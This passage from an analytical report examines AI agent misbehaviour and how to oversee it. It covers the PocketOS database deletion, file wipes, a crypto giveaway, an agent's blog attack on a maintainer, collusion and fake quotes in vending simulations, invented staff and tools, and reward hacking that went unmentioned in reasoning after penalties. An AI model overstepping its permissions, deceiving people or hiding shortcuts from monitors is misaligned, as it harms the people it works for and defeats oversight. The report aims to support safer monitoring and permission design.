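In simulations of running a shop for a year, the evidence favors the view that meltdowns are disappearing as models improve. The leading models no longer collapse early, even though the test is now longer than the original and includes dishonest suppliers. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. However, that simulation covers a different kind of work and measures misconduct, not meltdowns.

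An agent that completes a short job without a meltdown may still have one on a longer job. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a meltdown with each message. Over 5,000 messages, about the length of a Vending-Bench 2 run, the chance of at least one meltdown is 5%. Over 50,000 messages, it is 39%. The real chance per message may not be constant. It could rise as an agent's records fill with its own errors, or fall if somebody regularly gives it a fresh start. But if people give better agents longer jobs, meltdowns could become rarer per message without becoming rarer per job.

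It is plausible that meltdowns come back on longer jobs, but no published test shows whether they do. Gemini 2.5 Pro's weeks of writing about a hostile adversary in the AI Village fit the idea, but it was an old model by then. Khanal and colleagues' detector can't settle the question because it counts variety as disorder, and Hägele and colleagues' experiments involve much shorter tasks.

The third possibility, that meltdowns have been replaced by quieter misconduct, is partly right. Misconduct is common in Vending-Bench, and its victims can't easily detect it, since a supplier can't see that a rival's quote is fake. But the record doesn't show that meltdowns turned into misconduct. Misconduct fell with Opus 4.8, rose with Fable 5 and changed form in September, which looks more like the effect of each model's training than a stage that agents reach once they stop melting down. Misconduct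 also depends on opportunity, since an agent that declares its business dead on day 18 has little time to swindle anyone, and the first test had no rival agents to collude with.

For the same reason, the misconduct of 2026 doesn't show that the meltdowns of 2025 were precursors. The stuck valves at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island were part of the same sequence of failures, but the meltdowns and the misconduct start differently. The FBI email came from an agent acting sincerely on a false belief that the goods had arrived. A fake quote starts with an accurate belief about prices and a decision to misstate them. Correcting an agent's false beliefs would not stop it from lying, and might make its lies more convincing.

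The difference shows in the threats that both kinds of agent made. Haiku threatened a supplier with "total legal destruction" over goods that had already arrived, and gained nothing. Opus 4.8 warned rivals who had cut their prices that it had "far deeper reserves" and would outlast them in a price war. This threat was calm and plausible, and it was meant to protect an illegal agreement.

If meltdowns and deception were linked, models that melt down more often would also deceive more often, or agents would start lying after long spells of frantic messages. The only available comparison points the other way, since Opus 4.8 was both more disorganized and more honest than Opus 4.7.

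## What has gone wrong when agents held real money, credentials and accounts?

Agents with real access have deleted live databases, wiped hard drives, given away cryptocurrency and published an attack on a volunteer programmer. In most of these cases, nobody reported signs of distress in the agent before the damage. Emotional language tended to come afterwards, often when the owner asked the agent for an explanation.

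Most accounts come from the people who ran the agents, and these people often had an interest in blaming someone or selling something. The accounts are most reliable where two parties with opposing interests agree, as they largely do in the best-known case.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent running in Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. During the job, the agent's credential didn't match what the system expected. A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it act on a system.

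The next day, Jer Crane, the company's founder, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to his account, the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent searched for the token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single command, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

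The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old.

The agent used a Railway token. Crane and Railway agree on this, although they blamed each other for much of what happened. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, adds that the agent found the token on the customer's machine, so it belonged to PocketOS. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrongly describes it as a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

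The same command removed the backups too, so Smith is also wrong to write that the agent went looking for them, which would suggest a much more determined agent. The article is built around an interview with the head of AppViewX, which sells protection for AWS keys and other credentials, so the mistaken version happens to suit the company's product well.

Crane and Railway still disagree about how avoidable the broad token was. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over an account. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered narrower ones, though its website didn't make it obvious which to pick. Their accounts of the loss also differ, but only because Crane wrote before Railway recovered the whole database. The recovery came two days after the deletion, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). Railway also changed the command so that customers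 can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as they already could on its dashboard. PocketOS still lost a weekend of its customers' business and a lot of its founder's time, but that is far less than the three months of bookings in Crane's original post.

The "confession" that made the case famous came after the deletion, when Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation is plausible, but a model asked to explain a broken rule will write something that fits the question, whatever caused the action. Crane quotes nothing the agent wrote before the deletion except the command itself. The best evidence that the agent was calm is that it met only one error, made one bad guess and sent one command.

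### The right command in the wrong folder

In a more common accident, an agent that is supposed to delete something deletes the wrong thing. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the post, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports the deletion as an allegation.

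The fullest account is InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026). The developer was working on software that analyses old data on stock options. He told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven tasks went well.

For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to another location on the computer, and these pointed to the developer's live files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted live files. It deleted about 55,550 files in total, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. An article on the French site Developpez.com, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, traces the error to a clean-up script that the agent had written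 itself.

The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The deletion had also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but had lost their contents. InternetUA does not mention a recovery. Many Reddit users blamed the developer for neglecting basic precautions.

This agent had met no obstacle worth mentioning, and the same is true of a string of smaller accidents:

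- In a case that Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developer's hard drive* (2026) takes from Reddit, a user asked OpenAI's Codex for a short script to remove temporary Python folders. The script handled a quotation mark wrongly and emptied an entire drive.
- Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes Claude deleting three project folders in one command that also listed "~/", which stands for the user's home directory. The developer lost family photos, years of work and the stored passwords that Claude Code itself needed to log in.
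- On a Google support forum, the author of *CRITICAL BUG* reports that Google's coding agent, Antigravity, misread a folder's location and ran the deletion on the main hard drive. The agent had permission to run commands without asking.
- On the same forum, Saw_Moe, in *Claude deleted my one week work!*, quotes an agent admitting that it had tried to delete one folder and had removed the whole application.

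This has continued with newer models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup, deleted it, and then wrote "Sorry, typo". Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a developer who lost a home directory while testing protections against this kind of accident. Anthropic's safety system had switched that session to an older model, Opus 4.8, before the error.

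Human programmers make all of these mistakes too, and did long before agents existed. The PocketOS case is more worrying than any of them because the agent chose deletion to solve a different problem, then found the key it needed on its own.

### Two agents that sounded upset

In July 2025, in one of the earliest well-known deletions, an agent from the coding company Replit ran a command that wiped a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no further changes without permission. When he asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and panicked. It also told him that the data could not be restored, but he got it back.

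This is weak evidence that distress leads to damage because, as with the PocketOS confession, the agent gave its explanation after the event and in answer to a question. The agent could have been in something like the "desperate" state that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude, or it could have made an ordinary mistake and described it the way an apologetic employee would. Telling the two apart would require measurements from inside the model while it was working, and Lemkin had only its messages.

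The order of events is clearer in the June 2025 Gemini case that Engadget mentioned, where the agent reproached itself before deleting its code. This is the only known deletion that clearly follows the pattern of the comic episodes, from failure to despair to a destructive act. The damage was limited because the agent deleted its own work on one project. An agent in the same state with PocketOS's token could have done far more damage.

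### A gift of 52 million tokens

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000 in it, a Twitter account and access to trading tools. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, he says he told the agent to be itself and have fun. ForkLog, however, reports that he told it to turn the money into $1 million.

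Strangers created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and gave it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. When someone begged for money in its replies, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, send it to them and make fun of them in public.

Then the agent's session crashed because the name of a tool call was longer than 200 characters. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, normally prompts a model to save important facts before it shortens a conversation, but a crash skips that step. The agent had never written down that it already owned the 52 million tokens. Pash started a new session and told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up the habit again from these but did not learn its balance.

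A man soon asked it for four units of the cryptocurrency Solana, worth about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and only then checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them, and sent them all. At Pash's valuation, $300 would have bought about 35,000 tokens, but the agent didn't notice that the balance was about 1,500 times that.

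Estimates of the value of the tokens the agent gave away range from about $250,000 in ForkLog to $450,000 in Pash's post, with SolanaFloor's *AI agent accidentally gifts entire 441K memecoin holdings* giving $441,000. The recipient sold them all for about $40,000, probably because there were so few buyers that a quick sale pushed the price down. These estimates therefore overstate the loss by a factor of roughly six to eleven.

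Nobody could reverse the transfer, but Pash did not end up poorer. The agent had received the tokens for free, and the publicity brought in so many trading fees that its wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day, according to Pash. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* notes that this is one reason some people suspected a stunt. Pash's technical explanation is detailed and believable, but he is also the main source for what happened.

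The agent never showed distress. It announced the payment in a post saying that it would laugh if the uncle died, which was nasty but consistent with the persona it had used for days. If Pash had been watching for writing in all capitals and talk of catastrophe, he would have seen nothing unusual before the agent sent the money.

### An agent that attacked its critic

The case closest to an escalation involved no money. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a charting tool that programmers download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, which also ran on OpenClaw, offered the project a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about him.

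The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and claimed that he had rejected the code only because an AI had written it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* quotes the post at length. The post is angry but organised and readable. The news site Ars Technica later withdrew its own report on the affair because it contained quotes that an AI had made up.

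A few days later the agent's operator came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help. He said he had not ordered the post or read it before it went out, and he apologised to Shambaugh.

Only the operator's word supports the claim that the agent acted alone. 404 Media gives a good reason for caution: a lot of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, turned out to come from humans posing as AI. Shambaugh took the case very seriously. In a post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, he called it a first-of-its-kind example of misaligned AI behaviour in the wild and raised the prospect of agents carrying out blackmail threats.

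By this report's definitions, the attack is only partly an escalation. It was out of proportion to the rejection of a minor code change, and it resembles the press release that Claude 3.5 Haiku proposed issuing against its supplier. But Haiku reached that point after weeks of increasingly wild emails, while this agent went from a polite contribution to a public attack in one step. The agent also had not lost track of its task, since public pressure is one way to get a decision reversed. If the operator's account is true, the case is important mainly because the agent could publish anything about a real person without anyone reading it first.

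### The television season that no agent deleted

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge* a month before its premiere. According to a summary of the report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), anonymous sources claimed that the production company had given the agent access to the server with the edited episodes, and that the agent had permanently erased hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about any AI.

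Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 had investigated and found that a person had deleted the season by mistake and that the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors are cutting the show again for 2027. This case should not be counted as harm by an agent. TV4 is not a neutral party, but it had little to gain from blaming a person instead of a machine, and no named source has backed the original claim.

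### Did distress come first?

The table sets out what came before each loss.

| Case | What the agent was dealing with | Access it used | Loss and recovery | Meltdown or escalation first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, June 2025 | A coding task that was going badly | The project's files | The code it had written | Yes, self-reproach |
| Replit, July 2025 | Empty results from a database | The live database | About 2,400 records, recovered | Unclear; the agent mentioned panic only afterwards |
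| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | Rejection of its code | A public blog | Harm to Shambaugh's reputation; the operator apologised | Partly; one drastic step, no meltdown |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | A request for $320, after a crash | A cryptocurrency wallet | Tokens that sold for about $40,000; not returned | No |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A credential mismatch | A token it found in another file | A weekend of disruption; data recovered | No sign of it |
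| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Routine clean-up | The developer's computer | Live files and their history; no known recovery | No sign of it |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | No agent involved, according to TV4 | None | Months of delay; footage survives | Does not apply |

One of the six cases that involved an agent clearly follows the path that the comic episodes suggest. The smaller deletions resemble the last three agent cases in the table, although some of the accounts are very short.

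Underreporting seems unlikely to explain much of the missing distress, because owners and journalists like dramatic quotes. Crane put the agent's confession in his title, and the headline about the Opus 5 deletion includes its three-second apology. If an agent had raved for an hour before wiping a database, its owner would surely have mentioned it. The accounts could more plausibly be missing runs in which the owner saw the agent raving and stopped it before any loss, since hardly anyone reports near misses.

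But in the calm accidents, as in the vending machine runs, the agents acted on false beliefs that they could have checked in one step. The Sonnet agent that wrote to the FBI had assumed, without checking, that an expected delivery had arrived. The PocketOS agent assumed that its command would affect only the staging environment, Lobstar Wilde assumed that it had just bought everything in its wallet, and Claude Code treated pointers to live files as disposable copies.

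The course of each failure depended on the agent's tools. The Sonnet agent could do little except send emails, so its mistake grew into a crisis over weeks. When an agent has a delete command or a wallet, its first wrong action does the damage, so its worst loss may come before any meltdown.

This partly supports the idea that the famous runs were precursors, because in those runs, as in the PocketOS and Lobstar Wilde cases, the agent acted on a belief it hadn't checked. The later cases did not share the ranting that made the earlier runs famous. For someone reading the FBI transcript in 2025, the lesson that would have helped with the losses of 2026 was that agents should confirm a delivery before acting on it, not that they become dangerous when they start to rant.

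Companies' findings about their own agents support the same conclusion. Anthropic found stronger internal signs of positive emotion in Claude Mythos Preview before its destructive actions, and the Andon Labs agent that lost $49,000 in store credit was in a festive mood.

### Why nobody can turn these cases into a rate

A list of accidents can't tell a company how likely its own agent is to cause one. That needs a rate:

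rate = harmful incidents ÷ all agent runs

Nobody outside the companies that provide the models has a good figure for the denominator of this fraction, and the numerator is unreliable too. Several of the deletions above are known only because the owner posted about them on Reddit or a support forum. Most people who lose a week of work to a bad command probably restore a backup and tell no one, and a bank or hospital would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

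Public databases have the same gaps because they depend largely on press reports. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists three reports for the PocketOS outage, which left rental companies without their bookings. The database lists six for the rude blog post in the MJ Rathbun affair, including a copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh's own follow-up. The difference mainly reflects what people like to write about rather than how important the incidents were.

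Entries can also go out of date. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that mentions "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. A count of incidents made in mid-October would also have included the Swedish television season.

Even with perfect reporting, people would have to agree on what counts as one incident. Smith's article also refers to a breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which, according to public reporting, about 700 agents took part directly. That could be counted as one incident or 700. Similarly, if an agent made the same bad deletion on a hundred computers, the hundred losses would have a single cause.

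Smith also writes that "machine identities", the accounts and keys that software uses, now outnumber human ones in companies by 144 to 1. That ratio doesn't measure how often agents misuse them. Security companies also tell stories about agents, and they have an obvious interest in how people read them. Docker, which tells the story of the deleted home directory, sells software that isolates programs from the rest of a computer. Archit Lohokare, the head of AppViewX, told Smith about an agent that had to create a sample database for testing and filled it with real personal data, because nobody had told it not to. He thinks over-literal obedience, combined with more access than the job needs, is more common than rogue behaviour. That fits the cases above, but he didn't name the company, so nobody can check the story.

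The most important thing a list of accidents leaves out is the runs in which nothing went wrong. Without them, the table can't show whether distress makes an agent more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies run agents a million times and that the agent escalates in 1% of runs. Suppose also that an escalating agent is ten times as likely to cause a serious loss:

| | Runs | Chance of a serious loss | Losses |
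|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 990,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 |
| Escalating | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

Here 91% of the losses (99 of 109) come from calm agents, even though escalation is very dangerous. If six of these losses were picked at random, all six would come from calm agents about 56% of the time. So a table of accidents that all involve calm agents is compatible with Anthropic's finding that a desperate model is more likely to cheat or blackmail.

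In this example, making escalating agents as safe as calm ones would prevent only nine of the 109 losses. Engineers would prevent about 50 if they halved the chance of a loss in every calm run, for instance by making agents check what a command will delete. The real proportions could be quite different, and they would shift if escalations became more common or if agents in that state did more damage each time. To measure them, companies would have to record their uneventful runs as well as their disasters, and note for each run whether the agent had started to rant.

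## Would an escalation be noticed in time to stop it?

A person who read the transcript every half hour would probably have stopped the vending machine agent's email to the FBI, but would almost certainly have missed the deletion of PocketOS's database. Escalations are easy to catch if the agent rants for a long time before doing anything serious and somebody is watching. But agents can do damage within seconds, and people who have to approve an agent's actions soon stop reading them carefully.

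### How much time there is

According to Backlund and Petersson, most runs of the vending machine test took 5 to 10 hours. At 2,000 messages per run, that is one message every 9 to 18 seconds. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent searched for emergency contacts at message 190 and wrote to the FBI at message 359, so someone watching would have had about 25 to 51 minutes to step in.

Suppose someone checks on an agent at regular intervals, and trouble is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks. Then:

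chance of stopping it = (time from first sign to harm − time needed to react) ÷ time between checks

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the chance is simply 0 or 1. For a check every 30 minutes, the formula gives these chances:

| What the check has to stop | Time available | Reviewer reacts instantly | Reviewer needs five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email to the FBI | 25–51 minutes | 85–100% | 68–100% |
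| The same agent's first email to an "Executive Team" | 27–54 seconds | 1.5–3% | 0% |
| Claude Code's deletion of 48,218 files | 103 seconds | 6% | 0% |
| The deletion of PocketOS's database | 9 seconds | 0.5% | 0% |

The time available to stop the two emails starts at the search for emergency contacts. For the deletions, it starts when the deletion does, because nobody reported an earlier warning sign. To have even a 50% chance of catching the PocketOS deletion, someone would have had to check every 18 seconds and react instantly.

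The agent sent its first drastic email only three messages after the search. If it had made a large payment at that point instead, a check every half hour would almost certainly not have stopped it. The FBI email was easier to catch because the agent first spent another 166 messages closing its business and complaining about fees.

In a real shop, a reviewer would probably have had more time to step in. The agent wrote to the FBI about a daily fee it noticed after closing the business, and without a simulated clock it would probably have had to wait overnight for that fee. But a reviewer might not have reacted to the search at message 190, since a sensible shopkeeper with a broken machine might search for the same thing.

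Claude 3.5 Haiku gave even more warning. If its run went at the same speed, 69 to 139 minutes passed between its order for a "nuclear legal intervention" and the message that raised its claim to $54,520.50, which is enough time for at least two half-hourly checks.

### How Andon Labs watched its machines

In the summer of 2025, Andon Labs had only seven vending machines, so its staff could still read almost every customer conversation. But they could not keep up with all the agents' messages to each other, reasoning and tool calls. So the company ran other language models, which it calls oversight agents, alongside the ones running the shops to look for clear misbehaviour or obviously harmful content and report it immediately.

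To save money, Andon Labs had each oversight agent read only a short stretch of messages at a time. The stretches overlapped so that an important exchange would not be split between two of them. Occasionally, Andon Labs also exported the agents' histories, divided them into much longer overlapping chunks and had a reasoning model search them for misbehaviour. It asked the agents every day to reflect on their goals and actions, and it monitored both their answers and the notes it had told them nobody else could see.

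Andon Labs admits that the short stretches an oversight agent reads lack context, so it often can't tell whether a claim is true. For example, an agent running on GPT-5 told Axel Backlund that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart and left the final click to a person. No such script existed, but when Backlund pressed for details, the agent supplied a name for the tool, a list of its inputs and a description of its output. Backlund knew which tools the agent had, but a model reading only those messages would have seen a competent technical explanation.

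The short stretches should work better for detecting the known meltdowns, since one message about an "empire nuclear payment apocalypse" is enough to raise an alarm. They are less suited to finding the mistake that led to a meltdown, because a reader who had not seen the earlier delivery email might have believed the Sonnet agent's first emails about a system failure.

Reviewing the longer histories can reveal such a mistake, but possibly only after the agent has sent its emails or made its payments. The arrangement sounds sensible, but nobody outside the company can tell how well it worked, because Andon Labs gives no figures for how many problems each method caught, missed or reported wrongly.

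Even a perfect alarm can't stop an escalation unless someone responds to it. In the payment crisis, the agent melted down because the people who could have calmed it were absent.

### How closely people pay attention

Many companies rely on an approval step. Claude Code, for example, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this leads to approval fatigue, where people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of requests at that time. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

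A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Most commands are harmless, so even an attentive person would approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they read some of what they are shown, although people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

An experiment gives much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

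If the invented company's reviewers let 5% of harmful actions through, they would cut its expected loss from $5,000 to $250. If they let through 86.4%, as the testers did, the expected loss would fall only to $4,320.

The testers may have been less careful than people are at work, because they were in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose. A reviewer might be more alert if an agent wrote in all capitals, but the experiment did not test that. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it offers an automatic check as the alternative.

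People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

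Anthropic suggests that as users gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and its study found that people interrupt more on those. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%) or because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it.

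People are also less involved when agents do complicated work. In a sample of tool calls from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Noticing a problem late is often good enough, because most of what agents do can be undone. Claude classified the tool calls in Anthropic's study and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. However, Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and escalating agents mostly send emails.

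### Checking each action before it happens

It doesn't matter that a deletion takes only nine seconds if the check comes before the action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they happen and blocks those it considers dangerous. The agent then usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026.

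The automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown the testers. For the invented company, that would reduce the expected loss to about $550. The testers caught only six of the commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped only 89.6%. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the check is better than constantly asking people for confirmation, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

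The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Data from real use also favours the check, though less convincingly than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work.

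In the version Anthropic first described, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's other writing or the tool results. Anthropic removed the agent's writing so that its justifications could not lead the check to approve a bad action. A rant therefore does not affect the verdict unless it is part of a tool call, such as an email.

This design suits the PocketOS case well. Anthropic's examples of what the check should block include an agent that gets a login error and starts searching for other credentials. The 48,218 deleted files would have been harder to save, because a command to clear a test folder looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the folder points to live files. The check lacks context here, as Andon Labs' oversight agents did.

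A stricter check would catch more but also raise more false alarms. Auto mode first applies a quick filter, then has the model reason carefully about anything the filter flags. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. If people had to review all 850 actions flagged by the filter, they would probably soon approve them without reading.

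### Why a calm transcript proves little

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can sometimes catch a problem that the agent's actions don't reveal. *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, tested this on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. GPT-4o was much better at spotting reward hacking by another model when it could read that model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

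An example from Andon Labs shows why reading an agent's reasoning can help. When Lukas Petersson asked an agent who set its prices, it described a pricing team that did not exist. He asked for the members' names, and the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had none. It then invented four people and confidently presented them to him as real. The reasoning did not appear in his side of the conversation.

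Anthropic, however, found that its check performed worse when it also read the agent's writing and tool results. The two findings are compatible because the monitors are meant to catch different problems. A shortcut in a program can look like an ordinary solution unless the monitor also reads the model's reasoning. A dangerous deletion is usually visible in the command, and the agent's explanation may only make it sound reasonable. Anthropic considers the two kinds of monitoring complementary.

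Reading an agent's words is much less useful for showing that nothing is wrong. Google's evidence comes from a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google analysed this run, which was small and not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of such pressure (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

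During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Meanwhile, its use of terms related to reward hacking fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the model by its words would have thought its behaviour had improved.

If the 26% is a rise in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 the model took at the start, it would have taken 126 at the end. It would have left about 11 of the 100 unmentioned, and about 46 of the 126. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, so most of the increase in unmentioned shortcuts would have come from the model taking more shortcuts.

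In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often. Even with the penalty, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of them at the end, so its reasoning was still worth reading.

The experiment was about shortcuts, not distress, but a company that wants fewer embarrassing transcripts could have a similar problem. If it penalised words such as "URGENT" and "catastrophe", its agents would probably use them less, even if they kept sending unjustified threats.

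Other evidence makes a calm tone hard to trust. When Anthropic steered Claude toward desperation, it sometimes sounded composed while cheating, and most of the agents that caused real losses showed no sign of alarm beforehand. Monitoring an agent's tool use doesn't solve the problem either. The entropy measure from *Beyond pass@1*, for instance, would not distinguish a command that deletes a temporary folder from one that deletes a company's database.

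## Which tools should an agent that may escalate be allowed to use?

An agent can usually be allowed to read and take notes freely, and to send email and make small payments within limits. It should need a person's approval before it writes to strangers, posts in public or permanently deletes anything, and it should never hold passwords or keys. These limits work even if nobody notices a problem, and they restrain a calm agent with a false belief as much as one that rants.

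### Eight tools and four permissions

An agent's owner can let it use a tool freely, within limits, only with approval, or not at all. The choice depends on how much harm the tool could do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the main factors, including whether the agent can change data or only read it, whether it can reach systems outside the company, and how easily someone can reverse its actions.

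The table below applies these factors to eight tools. Nobody has tested this exact set of permissions on escalating agents, so the choices are based on the known cases.

| Tool | What an escalating agent could do | Can the owner undo it? | Permission that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Gather private details that later end up in an email or post | Nothing to undo until the data leaves | Free, for data the job needs |
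| Writing internal notes | Fill its own memory with a false crisis | Yes, with earlier versions | Free, but no access to logs |
| Emailing known contacts | Threaten a supplier every day | No, though an apology may help | Within limits; complaints need approval |
| Emailing strangers or authorities | Report an imaginary crime | No | With approval |
| Posting publicly | Accuse a named person of fraud | Rarely, because copies remain | With approval, or not at all |
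| Paying | Buy goods nobody needs, or pay a fraudster | Sometimes, through a refund | Within limits; new payees need approval |
| Changing or deleting data | Wipe a live database | Only with a backup it can't reach | Changes within limits; permanent deletion with approval |
| Using or finding credentials | Gain any other power in this table | The owner can cancel the credential, but not its past use | Use only through a separate program; no searching for new ones |

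An owner should make it easy for an agent to check facts, such as whether a delivery has arrived. But reading becomes dangerous when the agent can also send information out. For example, an agent that can open customer records and post publicly can publish those records. Web pages and incoming emails can contain instructions that trick the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

Notes can't hurt outsiders directly, but they can keep a false crisis going. The agent also shouldn't be able to change its logs, the records that software keeps of its actions, on its own. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends denying agents write access to logs and holding any deletion request until a human reviews it. Otherwise, an agent that believes an adversary is inside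 its computer, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, might erase the evidence that it is wrong.

### Why written instructions are not enough

An instruction to ask first is weaker than a limit on an agent's permissions, because an agent that loses the instruction can still act. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting, then watched it rapidly delete emails from an inbox and had to shut down the computer to stop it. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, reports that Yue had tested the agent on a dummy inbox, but the real one was too big and the agent lost its original instruction. An agent on a long run could lose its instructions in the same way.

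The program between the model and its tools should enforce the owner's rules, because the agent can't change them there, even if it responds angrily to a refusal. The program checks each tool call against the rules, then carries it out, holds it until a person approves it, or refuses it.

### Access and credentials

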